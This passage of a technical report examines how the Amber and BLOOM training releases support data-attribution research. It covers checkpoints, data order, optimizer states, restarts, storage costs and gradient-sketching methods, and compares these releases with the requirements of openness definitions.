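To train Amber, LLM360 combined seven text collections, shuffled them and split them into 360 equal chunks. The training program saved the weights after each chunk. The full dataset has about 1,259 billion tokens, so each chunk holds 3.5 billion tokens, or 1.7 million sequences. Each step used 2,240 sequences, ten for each of the 224 GPUs, so a chunk took about 762 steps and the whole run about 274,000. Replying to users in *Inquiry on Open-Sourcing Model Checkpoints*, LLM360 staff confirmed that the checkpoints are evenly spaced and that each data file corresponds to one checkpoint.

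Amber's evenly spaced checkpoints work well for most of the run, since they are closer together than OLMo's, which are 1,000 steps apart. They are too sparse at the start, because only two, at about steps 762 and 1,524, fall within the 2,000-step learning-rate warm-up. Pythia, by comparison, has eleven checkpoints by step 512.

Amber's checkpoints are numbered 000 to 359, and 359 is the final model, so checkpoint 000 most likely holds the weights after the first chunk of training data. If so, the release lacks the initial weights, and researchers would have to regenerate them from the training code and its seed before re-running Amber's first steps. Pythia models include a step-0 checkpoint, so researchers can re-run their first steps directly.

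### The order inside a chunk

The published files are already tokenized, so nobody has to repeat LLM360's tokenization. Each row has 2,049 token IDs (one more than the sequence length, because the model predicts each token from the ones before it) and the name of the source, but no document identifier. To trace a high-scoring sequence to a document, a researcher has to decode the tokens and search the original collection.

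The rows seem to be grouped by source. The first rows of the dataset all come from arXiv, which supplies 2.4% of the tokens, and the first 5 GB contain only three of the seven sources. In a shuffled file, almost any batch of 2,240 rows would contain all seven. Either the training program shuffled each chunk when loading it, or the model trained on the sources one after another, with about 18 steps of arXiv in every chunk. Shuffling seems more likely, since Liu and colleagues describe a global shuffle of the data.

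In that case, the step at which a sequence entered training depends on the data loader's code, its seed and how it divided the chunk among 224 GPUs. LLM360 released the training code, but Liu and colleagues give no seed in the paper. The public loss log could at least rule out that the model trained on one source at a time, since the loss would then jump at the same points in every chunk, as the run moved from scientific papers to books to web pages.

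### Skipped and repeated chunks

Four of the 360 chunks drove the loss to NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation). LLM360 skipped them, planning to return to them later, but they caused the same failure wherever in the run the team tried them. To complete the learning-rate schedule, LLM360 trained on the first four chunks a second time. The released model was trained on 356 different chunks, so about 14 billion of the published tokens may never have influenced it, while about 14 billion others were used twice.

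The model trained on the repeated chunks twice. The first time, the learning rate averaged about 2 × 10⁻⁴, and over 270,000 later steps could overwrite what the model learned. The second time, the learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁵, about a seventh as high, but almost no training followed. Attribution for these sequences has to add the effects of both visits.

Liu and colleagues do not say which chunks they skipped. It is also unclear whether the public files follow the planned sequence or the one the run used. LLM360 staff described them as the data "used exactly in the training". If that is right, files 356 to 359 should be copies of files 0 to 3. If the files follow the plan instead, their numbers shift by one relative to the checkpoints after each skipped chunk. By the end of the run, a researcher who matched files to checkpoints by number would be off by four chunks, or about 3,000 steps.

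A second test uses an experiment from the same paper. Liu and colleagues gave a checkpoint the first 32 tokens of 1,000 sequences from each chunk and counted how many of the next 32 it reproduced. Checkpoints reproduced the chunk they had seen most recently much better than earlier chunks. Running this test on a checkpoint and the few files numbered closest to it would show which file it had trained on last, and would take very little compute.

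LLM360 fine-tuned AmberSafe, a version of Amber trained to avoid harmful answers, from checkpoint 355 instead of the last one. Judging by the numbering, 355 is the last checkpoint before the repeats began. An attribution that traces AmberSafe's behaviour into pretraining should therefore use no checkpoints after 355.

### Amber's missing optimizer states

The LLM360 paper contradicts itself about whether Amber's optimizer states were released. The checklist has a tick for them, and the conclusion includes them among the released artifacts. But in a section on problems during training, Liu and colleagues write that they saved only the weights and that AdamW's state was reset each time the run resumed. This account is more credible because it is specific and the team suspects that the resets caused the NaN failures. The model page, LLM360's *Amber*, also lists 360 checkpoints and the full data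 sequence but doesn't mention optimizer states. Since the states weren't saved, LLM360 can't supply them on request.

The resets were part of Amber's trajectory, so a faithful calculation has to include each one and the unusually large step that follows it. Liu and colleagues do not list the restarts, but there were presumably at least four, because a run that hits NaN normally has to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

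An outsider needs that list because the same checkpoint, batch and learning rate can move a weight up if the run continues and down if it restarts with Adam's moments reset to zero, as in the one-weight model. Either could have happened at each of Amber's 359 boundaries between chunks.

At a restart, as at step 0, the saved weights are a complete training state apart from the data position and the random-number state. A few of Amber's weights-only checkpoints are therefore as good as full-state ones, if researchers can identify them. The public logs on Weights & Biases, a service for tracking experiments, include the loss, the gradient norm and GPU statistics, so restarts may appear there as idle GPUs or as bumps in the loss at the start of a chunk.

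Amber's training program at first saved the weights in bfloat16, although it trained them in 32-bit precision. Liu and colleagues suspect that this reduced the model's accuracy somewhat, which could only happen if the run restarted from the rounded files. If the run restarted from a rounded file, that file holds the exact weights the next step used; otherwise, it only approximates them. A bfloat16 file is easy to recognize even after conversion to 32 bits, because the last 16 bits of every number are zero.

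LLM360 released a second model with Amber, CrystalCoder, which has 143 checkpoints. It was trained in three stages with different mixes of text and code, and these stages are natural segments for SOURCE. Liu and colleagues also wrote that they had fixed most of Amber's problems in later training runs and would fully release a much larger model. For LLM360's later K2 models, a researcher should look for the optimizer files themselves rather than rely on a paper's checklist, since the same paper marked them as released for Amber.

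### BLOOM's checkpoints and its one full state

BigScience's *bloom intermediate* (2022) lists BLOOM checkpoints every 5,000 steps from step 5,000 to step 90,000, and then at steps 91,000, 92,000 and 93,000. The final model is from step 95,000, according to Muennighoff's *Update training statistics*. For most of the run, 5,000 steps cover 21 billion tokens, six times as many as between consecutive Amber checkpoints.

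BLOOM's full training state became public because a user, mayank31398, asked for it in *Finetuning BLOOM 175-B* to continue training the model with its original optimizer. Staff uploaded the state from step 95,000 and offered to handle requests for earlier steps. BigScience's *bloom-optimizer-states* still contains only that step, at 2.51 TB. According to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, each training checkpoint included 32-bit weights as well as the rounded 16-bit ones, so restarting from this state should avoid the rounding that affected Amber.

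Earlier states may survive in storage. BigScience's *tr11 176B ML*, the team's working notes on the run, has instructions for backing up a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, with one command for full states and another for weights only. The notes also set a minimum of one full checkpoint for every 10% of training. A researcher who needs an early state could reasonably ask for it, although the offer is several years old.

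BigScience's *bloom-7b1-optimizer-states* contains optimizer states for the 7.1-billion-parameter model at steps 325,750 and 337,500. At 512 sequences per step throughout, those steps correspond to about 342 and 354 billion tokens. *BLOOM* gives 341 billion as the total for the smaller models, which fits only step 325,750. Comparing the weights from both steps with the released model would show which step it came from.

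### How much of ROOTS is available

BLOOM was trained on the ROOTS corpus, which contains 498 datasets totalling 1.61 terabytes in 46 natural and 13 programming languages. BigScience distributes 223 of the datasets and holds back the others because of licences, privacy risks or agreements with the organizations that supplied the text. Some suppliers, such as the newspaper *Le Monde*, gave permission specifically for BigScience's use. According to *BLOOM*, researchers with a relevant project can apply through a sign-up form to join the work on the full corpus.

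The 223 datasets are 45% of the components, but their share of the text could be higher or lower because the components differ greatly in size. One source, the web collection OSCAR, makes up 38% of ROOTS. OSCAR is public, and so are BigScience's tools for filtering it, removing near-duplicates and deleting personal information such as social security numbers, so someone could try to rebuild that part of the corpus. However, one extra or missing document would shift the boundaries of the sequences after it, so the rebuilt corpus could contain the right text but divide it into different sequences from those used in training.

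The seed for BLOOM's 176-billion-parameter run is probably public. A project list copied by Ecosyste.ms includes the run's launch script, and *tr8 104B.slurm*, the launch script for a 104-billion-parameter trial run, sets the seed to 43. In *Slurm training script*, staff confirmed to malteos which public script had launched one of the smaller models. But the seed determines positions in BigScience's merged token files, which are in storage at the supercomputing centre. The notes mention no published shuffle index, and neither an index nor the seed would identify any text without those files.

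### Reconstructing BLOOM's schedule from its log

BLOOM's log is unusually informative. BigScience's *tr11-176B-logs* (2022) has collected training curves since training began on March 11, 2022, and the team copied the text log to a public page every hour. Each line quoted in the notes lists the step, the number of sequences used so far, the learning rate, the batch size, the loss, the gradient norm and the number of skipped steps. At step 85,376, for example, the gradient norm was 0.132, below the clipping limit of 1, so the gradient was not clipped.

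The log is essential because the batch size grew early in the run, which makes step numbers alone misleading. According to the notes, the team raised it from 192 to 2,048 sequences, in increments of 16, over the first 9,765,625 sequences. Given the number of sequences in the log, this schedule puts the end of the first pass through the data at step 85,375. The logged step is 85,376, so the run evidently followed the schedule. The next table uses the schedule to work out the other values.

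| Step | Batch size | Sequences used | Sequences if every batch had 2,048 | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 480 | 1.5 million | 10.2 million | 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 12,657 | 2,048 | 9.8 million | 25.9 million | 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 85,376 | 2,048 | 158.7 million | 174.9 million | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 95,000 | 2,048 | 178.4 million | 194.6 million | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

Each sequence also counts for more in small early batches. The gradient is an average over the batch, so at the same learning rate, one sequence in a batch of 192 contributes more than ten times as much to the weight update as it would in a batch of 2,048. TracIn scores divide the learning rate by the batch size, so this factor can change how early text ranks against late text.

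BigScience defined BLOOM's learning-rate schedule in sequences instead of steps. It planned a cosine decay over 410 billion tokens as an upper limit, but training ended after about 366 billion. The schedule gives a learning rate of 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ at step 85,376, which matches the log, and 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ at the end of training. A researcher who assumed that the decay finished with the run would use the planned minimum, 6 × 10⁻⁶, and understate the last updates by a fifth.

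The log also shows that *BLOOM* understates how much text the largest model repeated. The paper reports 25 billion repeated tokens, the difference between the 366 billion used in training and the 341 billion in ROOTS. In the log, the first pass ended after 325 billion tokens, perhaps because BigScience kept some text back for validation, and the remaining 9,624 steps used 40 billion. About one sequence in eight therefore entered training twice, but nobody outside BigScience can tell which ones.

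### Restarts and other interruptions in BLOOM's run

BLOOM's run stopped and restarted often. The supercomputer limited each job to 100 hours, so the run needed at least 25 planned restarts in three and a half months. One or two GPUs also failed in a typical week. The program saved a checkpoint every three hours, so a crash could lose about 100 steps, which the run then repeated from the last checkpoint. The log may have two entries for a repeated step, and the later one belongs to the trajectory that produced the released model. The notes also quote a line from an attempt with 16 sequences per batch, which the team abandoned because it was too slow.

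Unlike Amber, BLOOM kept its moments through these restarts, but one interruption did alter the state. On July 4, 2022, the team moved the run from 48 machines to 24 and had to convert the checkpoint to the new layout. Different GPUs held their own copies of some weights, and the conversion averaged them, which the team expected to change the loss only slightly. Each step took about 105 seconds, which puts the move near step 90,000 or 91,000. An exact replay across the move would need the conversion program as well as the update rule.

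*BLOOM* reports that the models were trained without dropout, but the notes list a rate of 0.1 and describe it as the training library's default. If the run did use dropout, a replay would need the random-number state from every process. The launch script should resolve this, since it contains the options the program actually received.

### Checkpoint-gradient sums and optimizer-aware scores

Amber is well suited to checkpoint-gradient sums. The files show roughly when each sequence entered training, so a researcher can use the checkpoints on either side of its chunk and ignore the other 358. The checkpoint before the chunk may be the better choice because Amber reproduces recently seen text better than older text, so a sequence's gradient is probably smaller just after its chunk than at the step that used it. The first chunk has no earlier checkpoint. Amber also meets SOURCE's requirements,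 and the repeated chunks can form their own segment at the end.

With BLOOM, a researcher can compute the same sums over 22 sets of weights, but only for text they can obtain. If BLOOM repeats a false claim in French, the true source could be a newspaper article that BigScience cannot share, and the highest-scoring public document may be only a weak match for it. The missing text also affects SOURCE, because estimating the curvature from the 223 public datasets gives them more weight than they had in training.

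Optimizer-aware scores can be computed for BLOOM at step 95,000. With β₂ = 0.95, the stored second moment reflects only about the last 0.1% of the run, so it can't replace the values at step 20,000. The scores show how training on a text next would change the finished model, even if that text was never in ROOTS.

Adam's second moment has to be estimated for Amber. The usual reconstruction uses the batches just before a checkpoint, but nobody can identify those if the loader shuffled the chunk. Since the second moment records typical gradient sizes, 100 random batches from the same chunk might do nearly as well. The first moment would still be missing, because it depends on the direction of the gradients from the last few batches. Liu and colleagues also do not give Adam's ε, which has to come from the training code.

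### Windows within the run and exact replay

Unrolled attribution over a window starts from a full state and follows the run forward. BLOOM's only public full state is from the last step, 95,000, so the original run has no later steps to attribute, even with a complete copy of ROOTS in the right order. A researcher can continue training from that state on new text and attribute the new steps, as Lee and colleagues did with their 100-step continuations, but the result would not describe how BLOOM learned from ROOTS.

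The final state also does not determine the path that led to it. The one-weight model, trained with plain SGD at a learning rate of 0.5, can reach the same weight in two ways.

| Order of examples | Weight after each step | Final weight without the 4 | Effect of deleting the 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 2 | 2, 1, 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 0, 4, 1 | 0, 2, 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 |

Both runs end at 1.5 after three steps, so they would continue identically from there, even though the 4 matters twice as much in one as in the other. With Adam, the final state would also include the optimizer's moments, but these reflect only the last hundred or so batches.

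Amber's release identifies the training batches at least to within a chunk, which BLOOM's does not, but it omits the optimizer states. A re-run with empty moments therefore drifts away from the original, unless it starts at a restart, where the original run's moments were also empty. If a researcher could identify a restart and reproduce the order of the following chunk, re-running the first 100 steps would follow Amber's own trajectory, with the right weights and moments. However, the first step after a reset is nearly insensitive to the size of any single gradient, as in the one-weight example.

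Neither training run can be replayed exactly to the released weights. A replay of Amber would have to include each reset and each rounded file, and begin from initial weights that LLM360 apparently did not publish. For BLOOM, the obstacle is mostly access. BigScience had the token files, the launch script and regular full checkpoints, so someone with access to ROOTS and the backups might be able to follow the run over a short stretch between two saved states. This is not possible for an ordinary stretch of Amber, because its optimizer moments no longer exist.

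### Retraining with data removed

Amber's release is most useful for retraining. To remove a document from chunk 350, a researcher can start from checkpoint 349, mask the document and train on the last ten chunks. At the speed of the original run, a chunk takes about 100 minutes, so this would take about 17 hours on 224 GPUs, and a control run would take another 17. Both runs have to start with the optimizer moments at zero. This is less of a distortion for Amber than for other models, because Amber's own training restarted the same way. Since the re-run will not reproduce the released weights, the comparison measures the document's effect on the control model.

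BLOOM's full state comes from step 95,000, which is too late for this experiment because the model had by then seen the whole training corpus once and part of it twice. Retraining would have to start from an earlier weights-only checkpoint, with empty optimizer moments and only the public part of ROOTS, which would amount to training a different model on a different corpus. According to the notes, step 85,000 is the last public checkpoint from before the first pass ended. Comparing it with the final model shows what another 10,000 steps, nearly all on repeated text, changed, but can't separate the effect of repeated text from the effect of longer training.

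## Storage costs, cheaper substitutes and openness definitions

The four releases most often lack optimizer states, which are also among the largest files a release can contain. An AdamW state is three times the size of the weights, so at 32-bit precision it takes 12 bytes per parameter, or 84 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model. The step number, data position and random-number state add very little.

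BLOOM's one public state takes up 2.51 TB, or about 14 bytes per parameter. The 16-bit copy of the weights in BLOOM's checkpoints would explain the two bytes beyond the 12 counted above. Liu and colleagues, who built the dattri-LLM library, count 16 bytes per parameter because they include the gradient, which a program needs in memory during a step but has no reason to save.

The next table gives sizes for a 7-billion-parameter model on Amber's schedule of 1.26 trillion tokens, about 274,000 steps and 360 checkpoints.

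| Artifact | One copy | Whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in 16-bit precision | 14 GB | 5 TB |
| Weights in 32-bit precision | 28 GB | 10 TB |
| 16-bit weights and a 16-bit second moment | 28 GB | 10 TB |
| Full states at the 360 checkpoints | 84 GB | 30 TB |
| Full states at every step | 84 GB | 23 PB |
| Tokenized text, at two bytes per token | | 2.5 TB |
| Shuffle index, at four bytes per sequence | | 2.5 GB |
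| Log, at 500 bytes per step | | 0.14 GB |
| Seed | | A few bytes |

Developers are unlikely to publish a state for every step. For the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, all 143,000 states would take about 12 PB. Amber's steps lasted about 8 seconds, so saving every state of a 7-billion-parameter model at that speed would mean writing more than 10 GB a second for 25 days. The shuffle index, log and seed together take up less than a ten-thousandth of the space of the 360 full states, so storage space is a poor reason to leave them out.

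Developers already save full training states so that they can restart after a crash. Publishing these states requires no extra training, but it takes disk space and bandwidth. BLOOM's program saved a state about every 100 steps, and keeping them all would have taken about 2.4 PB.

A developer who cannot afford to publish full states could publish only the second moment, which is all that an optimizer-aware score at a checkpoint needs. Rounding it to bfloat16 changes each value by at most 0.4%. The standard 16-bit format would not work because squared gradients are usually much smaller than 0.00000006, which is about the smallest positive number it can hold. The bfloat16 file saves two thirds of the space, but nobody could restart training exactly from it.

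### Publishing a few short windows

A developer can also publish complete records for a few short windows of training. For a 100-step window of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the starting state takes 83 GB and the batches take 0.4 GB. The final 32-bit weights, which are useful as a check, take another 28 GB. Twenty such windows would take 2.2 TB, compared with 13 TB for full states at all 154 of Pythia's checkpoints.

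In tests by Lee and colleagues, MAGIC predicted retraining well over windows of this length. But twenty windows contain only 2,000 of 143,000 steps, so a given sequence has about a 1.4% chance of being in one. The scores also measure an example's effect on the model at the end of its window, not on the released model.

Later users cannot add a window, so the developer's choice of windows matters. It would be sensible to keep the restart files until training ends, then use the finished loss and evaluation curves to choose windows, for example around the point where the model learned arithmetic.

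The resources needed to use a window depend on how much of the gradient the researcher keeps. Liu and colleagues tested this by training three language models for another 16 AdamW steps on 512 short sequences. They retrained each model 50 times, leaving out one sequence each time, and measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss on 64 test sequences. Every method ran on one GPU with 183 GB of memory. A "mask" in the table is a random subset of the entries in each layer's gradient, and each score is an average over ten masks.

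| Method | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | OLMo 3, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, all entries | 0.845 in 1,137 s | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| AdamW-influence, masks of 8,192 entries | 0.762 in 28 s | 0.639 in 103 s | 0.633 in 170 s |
| AdamW-influence, masks of 512 entries | 0.680 in 10 s | 0.526 in 51 s | 0.437 in 73 s |
| MAGIC | 0.833 in 1,265 s | Out of memory | Out of memory |
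| SOURCE | 0.773 in 846 s | 0.275 in 28,026 s | Out of disk space |

Masking makes a window of a 7-billion-parameter model feasible on one GPU, but clearly reduces accuracy. The test took 170 seconds. A 100-step Pythia window contains 3,200 times as much text, so it would take about six days if the time grew in proportion.

### Logging compressed gradients during training

A developer could also save a compressed copy, or sketch, of every example's gradient during training, as Wang and colleagues did for data value embedding. Later researchers would then not need to replay the training run.

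*Traceprop* (Nautival, 2026) describes a tool that computes a small sketch of each example's gradient without building the full gradient. For a linear layer, an example's gradient is the sum over tokens of the outer product of the layer's input vector and the gradient at its output. The tool captures both vectors during the ordinary backward pass, shrinks each with a small random matrix and multiplies the results. The dot product of two sketches equals, on average, the dot product of the original gradients, so a researcher can score a new test item by sketching its gradient in the same way.

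The simplest form of Traceprop stores 512 numbers per example, about 2 KB, and covers only the last block of the model. The 146 million sequences in a Pythia run would take 300 GB. The form that tracks all layers reduces each layer to a small grid of numbers. With 8 by 8 grids and the 66 layers that Nautival tracked in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, a sequence would take about 17 KB and the whole run 2.5 TB, about as much as thirty full states. Scaling up the storage that Wang and colleagues needed for their test on 1% of the Pile gives about 17 TB for the full dataset.

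Traceprop added 2.6% to training time on the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and 11.3% on the 6.9-billion one, compared with 10.7% and 27.0% for the fastest setting of LogIX, an existing tool. The two models used different number formats, and Nautival could not explain why the slowdown was greater on the larger model. All these runs were LoRA fine-tunes, so the slowdown in pretraining could be quite different.

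Evidence that the sketches give good scores comes from a very small model, on which Traceprop reached an LDS of 0.641, essentially the same as LogIX's 0.639. When Nautival fine-tuned a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to classify film reviews, no method scored above about 0.07. Nautival attributes the low scores to the task, because a pretrained model depends very little on any one fine-tuning example.

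Someone who arrives after training can score any new test item with these sketches, provided the developer also publishes the random matrices or the seed that generated them. Several other requests are impossible without repeating the run:

- Scores for layers that the tool didn't track.
- Scores for one document in a sequence that contains parts of several, because the sketch has already added up the tokens.
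- The gradient for a different training loss, such as one without OLMo 2's z-loss.

### Why Adam's scaling has to come before compression

Random projections like Traceprop's mix a gradient's entries together, so Adam's entry-by-entry scaling can't be applied afterward. Suppose √v̂ is 2 for one weight and 0.1 for another, and the projection adds the two entries. The gradients (2, 0.1) and (0.1, 2) both compress to 2.1. Dividing by √v̂ first would give (1, 1) and (0.05, 20), which add up to 2 and 20.05, and the correct sum can't be determined from the stored 2.1.

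The dattri-LLM library scales an example's gradient before compressing it. It recovers selected entries of the gradient, applies the optimizer's rule to them using the moments at that step, and stores the result. It selects the entries with masks because a mask doesn't mix the entries it keeps. The library can also record the moments for the same entries before and after each update. The batch gradient for those entries is then (m_{t+1} − β₁ · m_t) / (1 − β₁), which includes any clipping.

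These records are much larger than Traceprop's. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model has 196 linear layers that the library tracks. One mask of 512 entries per layer takes 0.4 MB per sequence, or 59 TB for a run of Pythia's length. The ten masks of 8,192 entries that did best on OLMo 3 would take 64 MB per sequence and 9.4 PB for the run, close to the storage needed to save every state. For one 100-step window, they would take 6.6 TB. The full state and the batches for that window take 84 GB and let a researcher recompute the same gradients. Logging this much detail makes little sense if the developer can publish the state instead.

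A researcher who has only unscaled sketches can partly work around the problem by scaling the test gradient instead. If v̂ is treated as fixed, dividing either the training or the test gradient by √v̂ + ε before taking the dot product gives the same score. The researcher can scale the test gradient with the v̂ from a saved checkpoint, project it and compare it with the sketches from nearby steps. This is a reason to publish the second moment even alongside logged gradients. The method ignores the example's own effect on v̂, and compression errors could be larger because weights with a small v̂ dominate the scaled test gradient.

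Liu and colleagues also index each stored gradient by a hash of its sequence's tokens and record the step that used it. With such an index, anyone who has a sequence could look up when it was used in training, even if the developer lost the shuffle index. The index would not reveal the text of sequences they don't have.

### Scoring many test items with fewer replays

MAGIC runs one backward sweep per test item. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) uses fewer sweeps and shares them among all the items. A sweep is linear in the test gradient it starts from, so starting from the sum of two test gradients returns the sum of their two lists of scores. The method runs sweeps from a few well-chosen combinations of test gradients and estimates each item's scores as the closest mixture of the results. Finding that mixture takes one extra pass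 forward through the run for each sweep.

In the one-weight model, one sweep is enough for any number of test items, because each item's scores for examples 4, 0 and 2 are the same list, (0.5, −0.5, 0.5), multiplied by that item's gradient. Real models have many weights and the lists differ between items, so using fewer sweeps loses information.

Chen and colleagues propose two ways to choose the combinations. MAGE is designed to reproduce the scores themselves, which favours test items with large scores. SPELL is designed to achieve a high LDS and gives every test item equal weight. They tested both on an image classifier and a 92-million-parameter language model, with 500 test items each and 1% of the training data removed at a time.

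| Method | Sweeps | LDS, image classifier | LDS, language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.909 | 0.995 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.454 | 0.545 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.335 | 0.393 |
| MAGE | 50 | 0.236 | 0.298 |
| Sweeps for 50 of the items only | 50 | 0.223 | 0.268 |

SPELL makes the best use of limited compute, but a tenfold reduction in compute loses more than half of the accuracy. It saves nothing for someone asking why a model repeats one false claim, because one item needs one sweep with or without SPELL. Each sweep requires an exact replay of the whole training run. If a sweep takes three to five times as much compute as training, 50 sweeps for Amber would take 10 to 17 years on the original 224 GPUs. The language-model test covered only a fine-tuning stage on 2,048 examples.

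The same algebra suggests that a developer could publish the results of each sweep and the forward pass after it. The sweep produces one score per training sequence, and the forward pass produces one number per weight. Neither result depends on the test item a researcher later chooses. For a 7-billion-parameter model on Amber's schedule, 50 pairs of these results would take about 1.5 TB. A researcher could use them to estimate the scores for a new test item from its gradient at the final weights, without replaying anything. The accuracy would depend on how closely the new item resembled those used in the combinations, and the results in the table cover only items that were used in them.

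*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) describes a method for predicting how a model would answer a given input if a given set of training data had been left out. The method requires a long calculation first, but users can choose both the input and the set afterwards. The stored record is the size of many models, and their number grows as one over the square of the permitted error. The calculation is slower than ordinary training by the same factor. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, an error of 0.1 needs storage for about 100 models, or 2.8 TB for 7 billion parameters, and an error of 0.05 needs four times as much. The proof relies on an assumption that Gunn calls stability, and the supporting experiments used microgpt, a tiny language model, so the method isn't yet an option for a model the size of Amber.

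### What openness definitions require

Two published definitions of open AI models mention some of these files. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in 2024. *The Model Openness Framework*, a 2024 paper, sorts releases into three classes. Class III, the lowest, covers a model and its documentation. Class II adds code, and Class I adds data and intermediate checkpoints.

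| Artifact | Open Source AI Definition 1.0 | Model Openness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Required | Required in every class |
| Final optimizer state | Example | Required in every class, "when applicable" |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Example | Required for Class I |
| Intermediate optimizer states | Not mentioned | Required for Class I, "when applicable" |
| Training data | Detailed description and sources required | Required for Class I |
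| Training settings | Required, as part of the code | Part of the training code, from Class II up |
| Training log | Not mentioned | Required for Class I |
| Data order and seeds | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

In draft 0.0.7.1 of its definition, the Open Source Initiative wrote that the parameters "should include" checkpoints from key stages and the final optimizer state, where applicable. It weakened this to "might include" in draft 0.0.8 and kept that phrase in version 1.0.

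The definition's data requirement also has a different purpose from attribution. It calls for enough information for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system". Someone could do that with a new seed and a new data order, but block rankings do not carry over between such runs. The Open Source Initiative's FAQ, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, confirms that the definition "doesn't mandate full reproducibility". The required code must include the "arguments and settings used" in training, which should cover the learning-rate schedule and could cover the data seed. But the seed is no use without the token files, and the definition allows developers to withhold data they can't legally share.

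According to the same page, Pythia, OLMo and Amber all passed when volunteers tested the definition, and BLOOM probably would if its legal terms changed. The OSI describes these results as part of the drafting process, not as certification. Amber passed without releasing any optimizer states, so a pass does not show that a release supports attribution methods beyond checkpoint-gradient sums and SOURCE.

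*The Model Openness Framework* has stricter wording, but its passage on final checkpoints first recommends the final optimizer state and then requires it. If it is required, Amber fails even Class III. BLOOM meets this requirement but lacks the full dataset needed for Class I. Of the Pythia models, only the 1-billion-parameter one has the intermediate optimizer states that Class I calls for.

The framework requires optimizer states from "key intermediate stages" without saying how many, so two or three might be enough. Enforcement is also light, since developers classify their own models through a web form that records a licence for each component, though other people can dispute the result. The form counts intermediate checkpoints and their optimizer states as one component, so a model released with checkpoint weights but no optimizer states could easily receive the top class.

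Both definitions mention the optimizer state, which can take tens of terabytes, but neither mentions the data order, which takes a few gigabytes. A developer could meet every Class I requirement and still leave outsiders unable to tell which training step used a given document.

### Checking newer fully open releases

Several groups outside these four projects released models in 2025 that they describe as fully open, including Hugging Face's SmolLM3, the Marin project's models and the Swiss model Apertus. File sizes usually show whether a release includes optimizer states, which the label "fully open" doesn't settle. A weights-only checkpoint takes two or four bytes per parameter, while one that also includes AdamW states takes at least 12 in 32-bit precision. For SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, that is 6 or 12 GB without optimizer states and at least 36 GB with them. For the 8-billion-parameter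 versions of Marin and Apertus, it is 16 or 32 GB without them and at least 96 GB with them. For other optimizers, the larger figure rises or falls by four bytes per parameter for each running average they keep above or below AdamW's two.

Researchers can't infer the data order from size, so they also have to look for a shuffle index or the files needed to rebuild one.
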